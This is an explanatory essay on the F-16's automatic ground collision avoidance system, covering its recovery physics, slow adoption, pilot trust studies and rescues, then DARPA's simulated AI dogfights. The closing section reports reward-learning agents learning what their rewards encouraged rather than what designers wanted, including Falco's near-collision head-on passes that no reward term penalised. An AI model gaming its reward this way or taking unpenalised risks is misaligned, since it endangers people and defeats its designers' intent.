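Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees towards flat ground at 500 knots, or about 257 metres per second, with its wings level. Assume that it pulls 5 g at once and keeps the same speed. The flight path then turns upwards at a rate of g(5 − cos θ) ÷ V, where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the dive angle at that moment. Meanwhile the aircraft descends at V sin θ. Adding up the descent from 30 degrees to level flight gives:

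height lost = (V²/g) × ln[(5 − cos 30°) ÷ 4] ≈ 222 metres

The aircraft descends at about 129 metres per second until the pull begins, so it drops another 193 metres if the pull starts 1.5 seconds later. The takeover must therefore begin between about 415 and 222 metres above the ground, because the pilot will regard it as a nuisance if it starts any higher and the aircraft will crash if it starts any lower.

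A real F-16 needs somewhat more height, because the pull takes about a second to build up. The system must also allow for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and its predicted path. All these allowances have to fit within the 1.5 seconds, or 193 metres in this dive. Better maps and faster processors therefore made the system safer and, by letting it start the recovery later, more acceptable to pilots.

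According to Burns, the engineers set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remained to begin a recovery. In the illustration, that is about 254 to 325 metres above the ground. An aircraft that kept diving would be only 193 metres up 1.5 seconds before impact, too low to recover. Burns's description of the pilots' limit as about 1.5 seconds from impact, and Aviation Week's similar wording, therefore cannot be literally right.

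The same formula shows why a fixed height does not work. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the aircraft loses about 795 metres in the pull-up alone, and the takeover has to begin between 1,129 and 795 metres. A system set to act at 415 metres would act too late to prevent a crash. If the engineers raised the setting to 1,129 metres, the system would take over from a pilot in a 30-degree dive about seven seconds before his last chance to pull up, long before he saw any need for it.

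Warnings also have to allow for the pilot's reaction time. Niedober and colleagues report that an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. In the 30-degree dive, a warning would have to sound at about 479 metres to be useful, but the pilot would consider any warning above 415 metres premature. Adjusting the warning cannot close that gap, so the engineers concluded that no warning in a fighter could be both useful and free of nuisance alerts. An automatic system can begin the recovery two seconds later because it does not have to wait for the pilot to react. The argument is weaker for airliners, whose crews do not normally dive at the ground and can be warned much earlier.

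### Why avoiding the ground came last

Skoog and his colleagues ranked three rules for the system:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions.

Under the first rule, the system may manoeuvre only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. Software checks the data and the commands, and if it finds a serious fault, the system does not intervene. MCAS on the first 737 MAX airliners did nearly the opposite, since one faulty sensor was enough to make it push the nose down. The drawback of the F-16's rule is that an unconscious pilot gets no help when the software finds a serious fault in the data.

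The second rule covers nuisances, such as an unwanted climb that can spoil an attack or expose an aircraft hiding behind a ridge to the enemy. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb et al., 2011) likewise ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft.

Ranking collision prevention last among Auto GCAS's priorities makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one design could prevent 98 per cent of crashes but annoyed half the pilots into disabling it, while another could prevent 90 per cent and every pilot left it on. If the pilots who disabled the first design were as likely to crash as those who left it on, that design would prevent only 49 per cent of crashes, while the second would prevent 90 per cent. This reasoning depends on nuisances leading pilots to disable the system, and experience with the earlier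 warnings had shown that they do.

### Locking the pilot out

Pilots wanted final authority over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override the recovery at any time. The team changed its mind after extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots. Skoog told Aviation Week that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet, and that even a slight override in the wrong direction could take it below its minimum height.

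The engineers blocked the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during the recovery. He could still pull harder, up to the angle-of-attack limit, to get away from the ground sooner. He could also cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or by pushing the stick forward with 19 lb of force.

This arrangement stops a pilot from disrupting the recovery with a small, instinctive movement, but lets him cancel it on purpose. The switch is under his hand, whereas a 737 MAX pilot had to reach for switches on the centre console. A disoriented pilot can still cancel a recovery that he needs. The engineers accepted that risk so that an alert pilot could cancel the recovery if the system was wrong.

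On the journalist's flight, the test pilot flew through desert passes about 200 feet above the ground, at 520 to 560 knots, with no unwanted takeovers. Later he imitated a pilot who had passed out. The aircraft was 55 degrees nose-down and descending at about 900 feet per second before the system pulled it out, 280 feet above an artificial floor the crew had set at 6,000 feet for safety.

The team had also made 29 flights and more than 350 test manoeuvres that autumn, which are stronger evidence than one flight with an expert crew. FlightGlobal reported that the system could eliminate 95 per cent of military accidents of this kind. The test pilots' confidence still had limits, and none of them would set the minimum height below 100 feet for dives at the side of a mountain.

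### Ready in 1998, in service in 2014

Aviation Week judged the system about 95 per cent ready for production and mainly in need of faster processors, but there was no funded programme to finish it. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter squadrons, was drafting a formal requirement, and the team demonstrated the system to the command and to a Pentagon test office in 2000 and 2001. The Air Force still did not put it into production.

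In May 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. According to Whitcomb and colleagues, the Pentagon set up a Defense Safety Oversight Council, and in 2005 it adopted a goal of reducing crashes into the ground by 75 per cent. A working group on safety technology recommended Auto GCAS as the way to meet that goal.

In its 2006 business case, the council made the same point about warnings as Burns and concluded that fighters could meet the reduction goal only with Auto GCAS. The council then provided $2.5 million to start a programme that would prepare the system for production.

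The financial case was attractive, though forecasts varied considerably. Skoog's 2009 briefing claimed a return of $23 for every dollar spent and projected that ground collision avoidance would save 62 lives, 81 aircraft and $3.7 billion across the Air Force's F-16s, F-22s and F-35s. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* forecasts that the system will save 10 lives, at least 14 aircraft and more than $530 million over the remaining service of the F-16 fleet alone. It adds that the savings might exceed $18 billion if the F-22 and F-35 had the system too, nearly five times Skoog's figure for the same three types.

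Excluding the $18 billion, both forecasts value each aircraft at roughly $40 million to $50 million, and much of the difference between them comes from the number of crashes they predict. That number depends on the size of each fleet, how long it stays in service and whether past accident rates continue. But the $2.5 million that restarted the work was a small fraction of the price of one fighter. FlightGlobal's *Savings in aircraft losses swing the argument in favour of auto-GCAS* reported in 2013 that the potential savings had overcome the Pentagon's slowness, and NLR says the same.

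The forecasts also relied on the claim that Auto GCAS would prevent 98 per cent of crashes into the ground. Cragg, in *Software proves effective in avoiding aircraft crashes*, quotes Skoog as saying that his team had studied past fighter accidents and based its tests on them. The 98 per cent therefore describes how the system would have done in past accidents, had it been switched on and working. This is good evidence that the design addressed the right problem, but pilots might fly differently with the system on board, and some future accidents would not resemble the old ones.

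Flight tests resumed in 2009. Skoog's plan required the team to simulate every run beforehand and to begin with at least four seconds of reaction time. The crew then reduced this margin to three seconds, two and finally 1.5, stopping sooner if they were not comfortable going further. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the tests took 141 flight hours and included about 1,600 automatic recoveries. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes the last flight, when the crew also checked whether the system would take over unnecessarily as they flew low among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada.

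The laboratory handed its work over to the fighter programme offices in 2010, and the Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its later F-16s in September 2014. These aircraft had digital flight control computers, so they needed only new software. Earlier F-16s had analogue computers with, as Burns put it, "no software to modify", so engineers had to design extra processor cards for them. The F-22 office kept the automatic recovery but replaced the terrain scan with a preset minimum altitude, which is simpler but does not account for the mountains below.

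### Who held it up

Brill and colleagues, who blamed distrust for the Black Hawk crash, also blame it for the long delay to Auto GCAS, which they say "met fierce resistance from the pilot community". They give no survey, dates or names to support this, and most of the people who tell the same story wanted the system adopted.

However, their accounts agree that pilots resisted the system, and they are unlikely to have all invented this. Sue Payton, a former assistant secretary of the Air Force, said that pilots did not want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, Skoog recalls "so much initial resistance from the pilot community". The pilots' objections were reasonable. Fighter pilots had spent years with warnings that sounded too early, and a system that took control that early would have been worse. The engineers accepted this objection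 as sound and designed the system around it.

Richardson (2017) instead blames decision-makers who assumed that pilots would never accept the system. That assumption could delay a programme even if it was wrong, because an air force that does not buy a system never finds out whether its pilots would have used it. Skoog also spoke of a duty to get the message to "the decision makers", who controlled the money. Many senior Air Force officers had been pilots, so the views of pilots and decision-makers are hard to separate.

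Some of the opposition concerned status more than the machine. Koltai and colleagues encountered the view that crashes caused by pilots passing out under high g or losing their sense of direction at night weed out the weak. That view was wrong about the danger, because both happen to skilled pilots too. But there is no record of how many officers held it, or of any decision based on it.

Lack of money is a much better documented reason for the delay. For its first 13 years, the system was a secondary part of other research. The funds ran out in 1996, a foreign air force helped to pay for the tests that followed, and a successful demonstration in 1998 did not lead to a production programme. A safety system was easy to postpone in favour of combat systems because nobody could identify in advance which pilots it would save.

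Early technical doubts were justified. The 1984 version could not look ahead and covered only part of the flight envelope, and aircraft of the period could not store enough terrain data. Engineers had solved most of these problems by 1998, so technical limits explain the first 14 years of delay better than the next nine, when there was no programme for the system. Testing and installation then took another seven years. In a 2009 briefing, Skoog counted seven accidents and five deaths that the system could have prevented since the final project began.

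Boeing has argued most explicitly against a similar system for airliners. A spokesman told Aviation Today (2018) that the company had seen no interest from customers and identified no "economic or safety benefit". He added that airlines would have to pay for certification, new equipment and retraining, and that Boeing's philosophy was for pilots to keep full control during a pull-up. NLR reports that engineers saw no reason why airliners could not have such a system, and recommends seriously considering it.

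Boeing is probably right that airlines would gain less than the Air Force, because their crews do not deliberately fly towards mountains, rarely lose consciousness and already get warnings with time to respond. But the benefit seems unlikely to be zero, since the Superjet captain in Indonesia switched off a warning that could have saved everyone on board. The F-16's manoeuvre would not suit every large aircraft. Burns pointed out that a heavily loaded transport might be unable to climb over a mountain and might have to turn away instead, so engineers would need to design and test a different escape manoeuvre.

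Before September 2014, only test crews and a few invited evaluators had flown the F-16 with Auto GCAS, so most of the squadron pilots remembered for resisting the system had never used it when they objected.

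## What F-16 pilots made of a system that takes over

The test pilots who had helped to develop Auto GCAS were the first who could judge it from experience. Researchers questioned 15 of them before the Air Force installed the system, then studied how pilots in the squadrons received it from 2015 to 2018. Joseph Lyons, who worked on most of these studies, says in Wright-Patterson AFB's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* that Auto GCAS takes full control of the aircraft, "which initially pilots did not really like".

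### Fifteen test pilots

Koltai and colleagues gave the test pilots an online questionnaire and then interviewed them about their answers. They also watched test missions, attended pilots' conferences and joined the pilots for meals and drinks after work. The 14 men and one woman were between 28 and 65 years old, and half had worked with Auto GCAS for at least two and a half years. Lyons and colleagues used the same 15 pilots for a paper on what made them trust the system, so the two papers are one body of evidence.

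The pilots marked the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with for Auto GCAS on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Most chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. This surprised the researchers at first, because fighter pilots learn to depend on themselves and to make life-or-death decisions. But the question covered only Auto GCAS, which acts for a few seconds when a crash is otherwise almost certain. A pilot could accept level 7 for that and still want a much lower level for navigation or weapons.

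Eleven of the pilots also plotted how their trust had changed. The graph had the system's perceived capability on one axis and trust on the other, with a diagonal line where the two matched. The pilots tended to place their starting points below the line, meaning they had trusted the system less than its capability warranted. Their final points were only slightly below it. Koltai and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to the scepticism that test pilots learn in training.

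The graph is weaker evidence of calibrated trust than it looks. The pilots supplied both measurements, and they plotted their starting points from memory, after they knew how the tests had gone. A pilot who badly underrated the system and trusted it just as little would still have been exactly on the line. The graph does show that these pilots remembered becoming more trusting as they saw the system work.

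Lyons and colleagues found that pilots trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms. The pilots accepted a takeover if it used much of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability and did not come too early. They also mentioned the system's record in tests, the familiar pull-up and the display that told them when a takeover was near. Even before flying with Auto GCAS, some trusted it more because they thought well of the engineers and managers behind it. Pilots said they were more willing to trust a new technology when another pilot presented it than when an engineer or a manager did.

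Some of the 15 pilots thought that only their colleagues needed Auto GCAS. Koltai and colleagues worried that pilots who thought this might not use it, since pilots who see no benefit for themselves have little reason to tolerate a system's faults.

They also worried about misuse. Three of the 15 said Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one admitted to flying lower, and feeling more comfortable there, because of it. A pilot who believes the system will always save him might dive later or fly closer to a ridge. The Air Force had partly invited this. Supporters promoted Auto GCAS as improving combat performance as well as safety, because decision-makers prioritized combat systems, and fighter pilots tend to use whatever gives them an advantage in combat.

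Pilots who fly slightly lower because they have the system seem unlikely to cancel its benefit. If it prevented 98 per cent of crashes into the ground, pilots would have to get into otherwise fatal situations 50 times as often to return to the old death rate. At 90 per cent, they would have to do so ten times as often. But a pilot who deliberately flies at the edge of the system's margin uses up the allowance for errors in the map or the aircraft's position, so the system may save him less reliably than those figures assume.

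The test pilots expected younger pilots, whom they called the "Nintendo" generation, to accept the system more readily than those who had learned to fly "by the seat of your pants". A few also thought that pilots from more conformist or hierarchical countries might comply with it more. The researchers could not recruit any foreign pilots, so this second idea rests only on the test pilots' impressions of other cultures.

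Koltai and colleagues acknowledged that people who had helped to develop the system might be biased in its favour, and they were right to say that squadron pilots might react differently. Mark Skoog, the system's most persistent advocate, co-wrote both papers. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and the pilots were frank about misuse.

### Whether to announce a takeover

The test pilots disagreed most sharply about two arrowheads, or chevrons, on the head-up display, the glass panel that shows flight data over the pilot's view outside. When Auto GCAS detects a possible collision, the chevrons appear at the left and right of the display, pointing at each other. They move closer together as the danger grows, and the system takes over when they touch.

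Pilots who liked the chevrons said they made the system easier to anticipate. A pilot who sees them closing can prepare for the computer to take over, or pull up first and keep control himself.

Opponents feared that pilots would use the chevrons as a gauge. The chevrons continuously show a pilot flying low how close he is to the last moment for a safe recovery, which he could otherwise judge only roughly. A pilot who wants to stay hidden behind the terrain, or beat a colleague in a mock fight, could fly with the chevrons almost touching.

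Developmental test pilots, who check that a new system works as designed, generally wanted the chevrons off unless a pilot turned them on. Operational test pilots, who check whether it is useful in squadron conditions, generally wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues suggested that squadron pilots might not need the chevrons if test pilots had already used them to work out how far to trust the system. That seems doubtful, because the test pilots gained their understanding by watching the system act many times. A squadron pilot who has never seen it act needs an explanation more, even if the test pilots can vouch for the system.

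The researchers proposed a simulator experiment in which some pilots would fly with the chevrons and some without, to see whether either group started to fly lower than before. Until someone runs it, both sides' predictions are plausible but have little evidence behind them. The concern persisted after the system reached the squadrons. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) also concluded that the display could change how pilots flew.

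### Asking the squadrons

The field study began the year after the Air Force started installing the system. According to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, researchers planned to visit F-16 bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, and they released a large survey in April 2015. The survey covered other new forms of automation as well as Auto GCAS.

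Of the 495 F-16 pilots surveyed, 142 were flying with the system. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) analysed those 142 pilots' views of it in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*. The pilots' trust was related to their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situations in which they flew. This broadly matches earlier laboratory research on trust, most of which used people with nothing at stake. But the pilots' attitudes and the supposed causes came from the same questionnaire, and influence could run in either direction. A pilot who already likes a system may well describe it as reliable and easy to understand.

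The survey was also done soon after installation began in September 2014, so even the most experienced squadron pilots had used the system for months rather than years, and most had probably never felt it take over.

Casey Richardson, one of the co-authors, used the survey to build a model of how pilots come to accept the system. Such models usually link people's beliefs about a technology to their intention to use it, and then to actual use. But the questions labelled "usage behaviour" in Richardson's model were about whether pilots could count on Auto GCAS, not whether they left it switched on. The answers therefore measure trust more than reliance. If they closely match the pilots' other opinions, that may only mean the survey measured the same attitude twice.

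Drawing on interviews, Ho and colleagues reported after the first year that F-16 pilots generally trusted Auto GCAS and had received it well. The pilots cited the lives it had saved, though they remained somewhat sceptical, as the test pilots had. When something went wrong, they tended to blame faulty hardware rather than the system itself.

That habit helps explain why an occasional fault did not ruin the system's reputation. A mechanic can replace a broken part, but a pilot who suspects the software has reason to distrust every aircraft that carries it. Pilots who make this distinction can be too generous to the designers, though, because a well-designed system should tolerate a broken part, and MCAS on the first 737 MAX airliners did not.

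Ho and colleagues unexpectedly found that a takeover did not damage a pilot's reputation. Given the old talk of crashes weeding out the weak, a rescue might have embarrassed pilots and given them a reason to switch off even a perfect system. The finding suggests that concern for status was a smaller obstacle in the squadrons than that talk implied, although pilots may not admit such a worry to an interviewer.

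In 2017 Lyons and several of the same researchers compared pilots with few flight hours and pilots with many. They expected the novices to trust Auto GCAS more and to be more prone to complacency, or relying on automation without watching it carefully. The novices did report more potential for complacency, but they trusted the system no more than the experienced pilots did. Flight hours are not the same as age, but the result gives little support to the test pilots' theory about the Nintendo generation. It also suggests that the novices needed training in the system's limits more than persuasion to trust it.

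The full sample for the three years was about 500 F-16 pilots and 70 F-22 pilots, the latter included at Air Combat Command's request, according to Air Force Research Laboratory slides published by the National Academies. Engineers used the results to improve the system, and the researchers passed information about its takeovers to the people responsible for it. Until then, according to the slides, almost nobody understood how the system was activating outside tests, even though its success depended heavily on not interfering.

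### "Ocho", 2016

In the field study's second year, Auto GCAS rescued a foreign student pilot, known publicly as "Ocho", who was learning to fly the F-16 with the Arizona Air National Guard. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates the rescue to 5 May 2016, and AOPA dates it to 6 May. Ocho was practising air combat against his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, who was flying another F-16.

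Ocho rolled his aircraft and pulled hard into a turn, following the instructor with his eyes. A turn at high g drains blood from the head. His vision usually narrowed gradually as this happened, which gave him time to ease off. This time he passed out without that warning, at a little over 8 g.

Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, drew attention to the head-up display video that Guy Norris of Aviation Week had published. The readings on the display allow a fairly exact reconstruction:

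- The aircraft was at about 17,000 feet when Ocho stopped pulling on the stick. Its nose dropped, and with the engine still in full afterburner it accelerated into a steepening dive.
- At about 12,300 feet and 587 knots, O'Sullivan called on the radio for him to recover. Ocho did not respond.
- Two seconds later the aircraft was at 10,800 feet and pointing 55 degrees below the horizon. O'Sullivan called again.
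- About two seconds after that, as O'Sullivan made a third call, Auto GCAS took over at roughly 8,800 feet and 650 knots. It rolled the wings level and started to pull up.
- Ocho came round at about the same moment and pulled back on the stick, briefly raising the load to about 9 g.

Ocho later said the next thing he remembered was "just waking up and hearing 'recover'". He levelled off with a few thousand feet to spare.

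The takeover at 8,800 feet wasn't early. A 5 g pull-up from that dive would use at least 3,800 feet by the simplified formula in the previous section, and the aircraft had to roll upright first. Ocho's own pull, which the design allowed, probably helped him finish with more room than the system had planned.

He could conceivably have saved himself, since he woke at about the time the system acted. But he would have had to understand where he was, roll the right way and pull, with perhaps a second left in which to begin. O'Sullivan had in effect been acting as a very good warning system. He recognised the danger correctly and called three times, but for several seconds this made no difference because the pilot he was calling was unconscious.

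Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a visit Ocho and O'Sullivan made to Edwards Air Force Base that August, at NASA's request. They met the test pilots and engineers who had proved that the system worked. By then, the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving four pilots, and video of one rescue was public.

### Saves, failures and deaths

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 rescues since late 2014, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Airman Magazine had forecast that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the fleet's remaining service, so the system has already passed the forecast for lives and nearly reached the one for aircraft. The first rescue was over Syria, within months of the system entering service.

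Counting a save means judging what would have happened otherwise. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but harder when he was awake and might have pulled up a moment later. Lockheed, which builds the F-16 and helped develop the system, has an interest in a high count of saves. But even if a few of the pilots would have recovered anyway, the remaining saves would still be a remarkable return on the $2.5 million that restarted the programme.

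Lockheed's page gives a count of rescues but not of unwanted takeovers, so it can't show how well the system avoided unnecessary interference. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2016 that the test squadron was still working on fixes for issues found in the field. The interviews suggest that the system interfered little enough to keep the pilots' goodwill.

Pilots have continued to die in crashes of the kind Auto GCAS was built to prevent, some of them in aircraft without it. On 9 April 2019 Major Akinori Hosomi of the Japanese air force flew an F-35A into the Pacific at high speed during a night exercise. He gave no sign of distress and did not try to eject, and the Japanese air force concluded that he had probably become disoriented. No operational F-35 had Auto GCAS at the time. In June 2020 an American pilot, First Lieutenant Kenneth Allen, died when his F-15C, which also lacked the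 system, hit the North Sea. He had lost track of his aircraft's attitude while intercepting another aircraft in cloud.

Major Stephen Del Bagno, an F-16 pilot with the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, died in April 2018 after losing consciousness during a practice near Las Vegas. He had flown upside down for about 22 seconds and then pulled more than 8 g, a combination especially likely to cause a blackout. He was incapacitated for about five seconds and had only just begun to recover when he hit the ground. An active Auto GCAS should have pulled up during those five seconds, which suggests that it was not active on that flight. The system is a problem for display pilots because their routines take them towards the ground in ways that a computer would classify as an impending crash.

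There are also accidents the system could not have prevented. In June 2020, First Lieutenant David Schmitz misjudged a night landing at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina and struck an antenna short of the runway. The impact damaged his landing gear, and he died soon afterwards when his ejection seat failed. A system that pulled up whenever an aircraft came close to the ground would make landing impossible.

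These deaths limit what pilots should expect of Auto GCAS, though they do not count against pilots' favourable opinion of it. In Fighter Sweep, a former F-16 pilot who flew with only the older warning recalls that it usually sounded late or very low, gave some false "pull ups", and could not move the controls. Pilots used to that warning had learned not to expect much of it, but there is now a danger that those who start their careers with automatic rescues will rely on them too heavily.

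### From the F-16 to other aircraft

More than 600 of the Air Force's later F-16s had Auto GCAS by the time Lockheed completed tests on the F-35 in 2018. Engineers had also finished testing the version for the National Guard's older F-16s, which needed extra hardware. Lockheed now includes the system in the F-16 Block 70, the model it builds for foreign air forces.

The Air Force began to receive F-35As with the system in 2019, seven years earlier than planned. The F-35's managers expect the system to prevent more than 26 crashes into the ground over the life of a fleet of more than 3,200 aircraft. By contrast, the F-16 did not get its system until 16 years after a successful demonstration. The F-35's engineers had a working design to adapt, and its managers could cite not only forecasts but also named pilots the system had saved.

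Lockheed and the government have also developed the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, which prevents collisions between aircraft, and combined it with Auto GCAS. Lockheed says these newer systems could save 34 aircraft, 25 pilots and $2.3 billion over 15 years.

Pilots may find an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions harder to accept than Auto GCAS, which prevents crashes into the ground. Fighter pilots rarely have a good reason to be one second from hitting a mountain, but they often fly close to other aircraft, in formation or in mock dogfights. This makes it harder to decide which interventions are a nuisance. Two aircraft may also have to manoeuvre in different directions at the same time, so each pilot has to trust what the system will do in both aircraft. The experience with Auto GCAS is grounds for optimism only if engineers take the same care to find out when pilots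 would have acted themselves.

According to the slides published by the National Academies, researchers have carried out similar studies of trust with F-35 pilots and helicopter crews. Helicopter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so a hard pull-up that would save an F-16 could be the wrong manoeuvre for them. Fighter pilots' acceptance of an automatic escape is therefore not evidence that every pilot will accept one.

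### What changed their minds

The test pilots said the system stayed out of their way. Lyons and colleagues report that the pilots became much more accepting once they no longer feared interference. This supports the view that the original objection was largely sound.

The rarity of takeovers can't by itself explain why squadrons trust Auto GCAS. A pilot who flies for years without a takeover learns that the system does not bother him, but he learns nothing directly about whether it will save him. Airline pilots tend to think less of ground warnings with experience, because they hear mostly false alarms. An F-16 pilot may have almost no experience of Auto GCAS acting, so he has to depend on what others tell him.

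That is why the rescues mattered so much. Most pilots had never been involved in one, but the survivors could describe what happened, and Ocho's rescue was on video. The video showed a pilot who felt no warning and made no obvious mistake in the seconds before he blacked out, which was hard to reconcile with the belief that only weak pilots needed help. Fighter Sweep's contributor, from an earlier generation of F-16 pilots, still saw the value of a system that would have saved people like those he had known.

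In slides included in *Distrust of Automation* (2021), published by the Australian air safety investigators' society (ASASI), military researchers also attribute the growth of trust to the interviews and surveys of pilots, the system's visibility, its transparent design and the engineers' willingness to keep revising it. Pilots may well have trusted the system more because engineers had listened to them, but these factors were all present together, and the researchers had no comparison group of squadrons that received Auto GCAS without the interviews or the publicity. A fellow pilot's recommendation probably mattered too, given what the test pilots said about who should present a new technology, though how much it mattered in the squadrons is unknown.

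Some pilots may also have just got used to a system that was there when they arrived. By 2026 the Air Force had been flying with Auto GCAS for nearly 12 years, long enough for many of the pilots who had objected to it to stop flying. Their successors never had to adjust to it after flying an F-16 without it. Pilots can still switch the system off, so leaving it on is in some sense a choice, but it may reflect habit or a squadron rule rather than a judgment about the system.

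The surveys cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they measured what pilots thought of the system, not whether they turned it off. A record of how often pilots did so, and for what kinds of flying, would show whether they had accepted it in the sense used here, and whether those who said that only their colleagues needed Auto GCAS left it on anyway.

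## AI agents flying F-16s, 2020 to 2026

Auto GCAS flies an F-16 for a few seconds at a time, using a recovery manoeuvre that engineers chose in advance. Since December 2022, AI agents have flown an F-16 through whole engagements and picked the manoeuvres themselves. Their developers train them at least partly by machine learning, so nobody can predict an agent's next move by reading a list of rules.

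The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. It wanted software to handle dogfights, close-range combat between aircraft within sight of each other, while the pilot on board directed a group of other aircraft. Tim Grayson, a DARPA director, explained the choice in Aviation Week's *DARPA*, saying that dogfighting was a closed problem that an algorithm could learn well, whereas machines were still a long way from making the intuitive decisions of battle management.

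### The simulated dogfights of August 2020

DARPA started with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition between simulated F-16s. Eight teams, ranging from Lockheed Martin to a firm of four people, had less than a year to train an agent. On 20 August 2020, an agent called Falco beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The five fights took about ten minutes. Falco came from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company. The pilot, known only by his call sign "Banger", had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course and flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours.

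Lockheed's agent came second in the tournament. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains how the team built it and reports that it also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0. Beating a trained pilot therefore did not depend on anything specific to Heron's method.

Neither side fired a gun. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was within about one degree of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage came faster at close range:

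damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

This rule favoured flying straight at the opponent. In a head-on pass at constant speed, an aircraft that keeps its nose on the target does half its damage inside about 1,230 feet. If it turns away at 800 feet, it gives up more than a fifth of the damage it could have done. Lockheed's agent tended to break off at about that distance to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's kept flying at its opponent and won the final.

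### Training by trial and error

Heron and Lockheed both used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. Each agent was a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turned inputs, including the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, into settings for the flight controls and throttle. An untrained agent chooses almost at random. Over many simulated fights, the training program adjusts the network so that choices that led to more reward become more likely. Lockheed's method also gave some reward for varied choices, so that the agent kept trying new actions.

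The agent has to weigh later rewards as well as the next one, so it learns to maximise a discounted sum:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present decision, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Pope and colleagues set γ at 0.99. Most parts of their agent made 50 decisions a second, so a reward one second away counted for about 61 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 8 per cent.

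An untrained agent almost never points within one degree of an opponent, so it could learn little from the damage score alone. Lockheed's engineers took advice from fighter pilots and added smaller rewards for getting behind the opponent and closing in, and penalties for flying too low or straying into the opponent's sights. They trained three networks with different rewards, one to hold a position behind the opponent and two to shoot, one more aggressively than the other. A fourth network chose among them ten times a second. Because it made fewer decisions per second than the other three, the same γ gave a reward five seconds away about 61 per cent of full weight.

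An agent learns what its rewards and simulator encourage, which may not be what its designers want. During training, Lockheed's engineers made the aircraft ten times harder to destroy so that the networks that controlled shooting would get more practice. They later suspected that this had taught the agent to favor a good position over immediate damage. The agent also had no information about how much damage its opponent had already taken, and it let some nearly beaten opponents escape.

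Heron trained Falco for about five weeks against 102 other agents. Aviation Week reports that Falco fought billions of dogfights and gained the equivalent of 30 years' experience, but only about 16 million one-minute fights fit into 30 years. The billions are more likely to be individual decisions, which Falco made about ten times a second.

### What pilots objected to

The simulator gave Falco the exact position and motion of both aircraft, which no pilot has in the air because real sensors have errors and gaps. Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who provided commentary on the event, called Falco's aim "superhuman". But he warned that the simulation was a long way from real F-16 combat training, according to Aviation Today (2020).

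Falco also broke the safety rules that pilots train under. FlightGlobal reports that during training, American pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gun shots at an angle of more than 135 degrees, which rules out firing head-on. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Falco flew straight at its opponents and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Banger said his training had made him uncomfortable with such passes and that the agent exploited that discomfort.

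Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran ACE, welcomed Falco's flying because it explored tactics that the Air Force considers too risky for people. Training rules would not bind a pilot in a war, but a head-on pass would still be dangerous. If two fighters are closing at 1,200 miles per hour, a pilot who is still aiming when they are 500 feet apart has less than 0.3 seconds to avoid a collision. Pope and colleagues list eight reward terms for Lockheed's agent, and none penalises a head-on collision. Without such a penalty, training does little to make an agent favour a wide miss over a narrow one.

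Some features of the simulation helped Banger. He felt none of the g-forces that would have worn him down in a real fight, and his virtual-reality display pointed to the opponent when it left his view. He could also change his tactics between fights, while Falco could not learn during the event. In the last fight he descended towards 1,000 feet, the height below which an aircraft automatically lost. Heron's agents had often flown below that height in earlier trials, but the company had since concentrated on training Falco to avoid it.

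The objections were sound, and they concerned how far the score applied outside the simulator. Banger told Aviation Week that he would show "a lack of integrity" if he claimed not to trust the agent's fine control and its ability to score kills. He said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot at a real enemy. In Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), Mock said that the trials were not "definitive", but that the AI worked in this specific scenario.

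### From the simulator to the X-62A

Pope and colleagues found that an agent could be sensitive to tiny numerical differences even in simulation. When they ran the same network on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about a millionth. At 50 decisions a second, these differences built up until some wins became losses. The engineers solved the problem by cutting off the later decimal places. The differences between a real F-16 and a simulated one are much larger, because the real aircraft's sensors are imperfect, its control surfaces take time to respond and the air around it moves.

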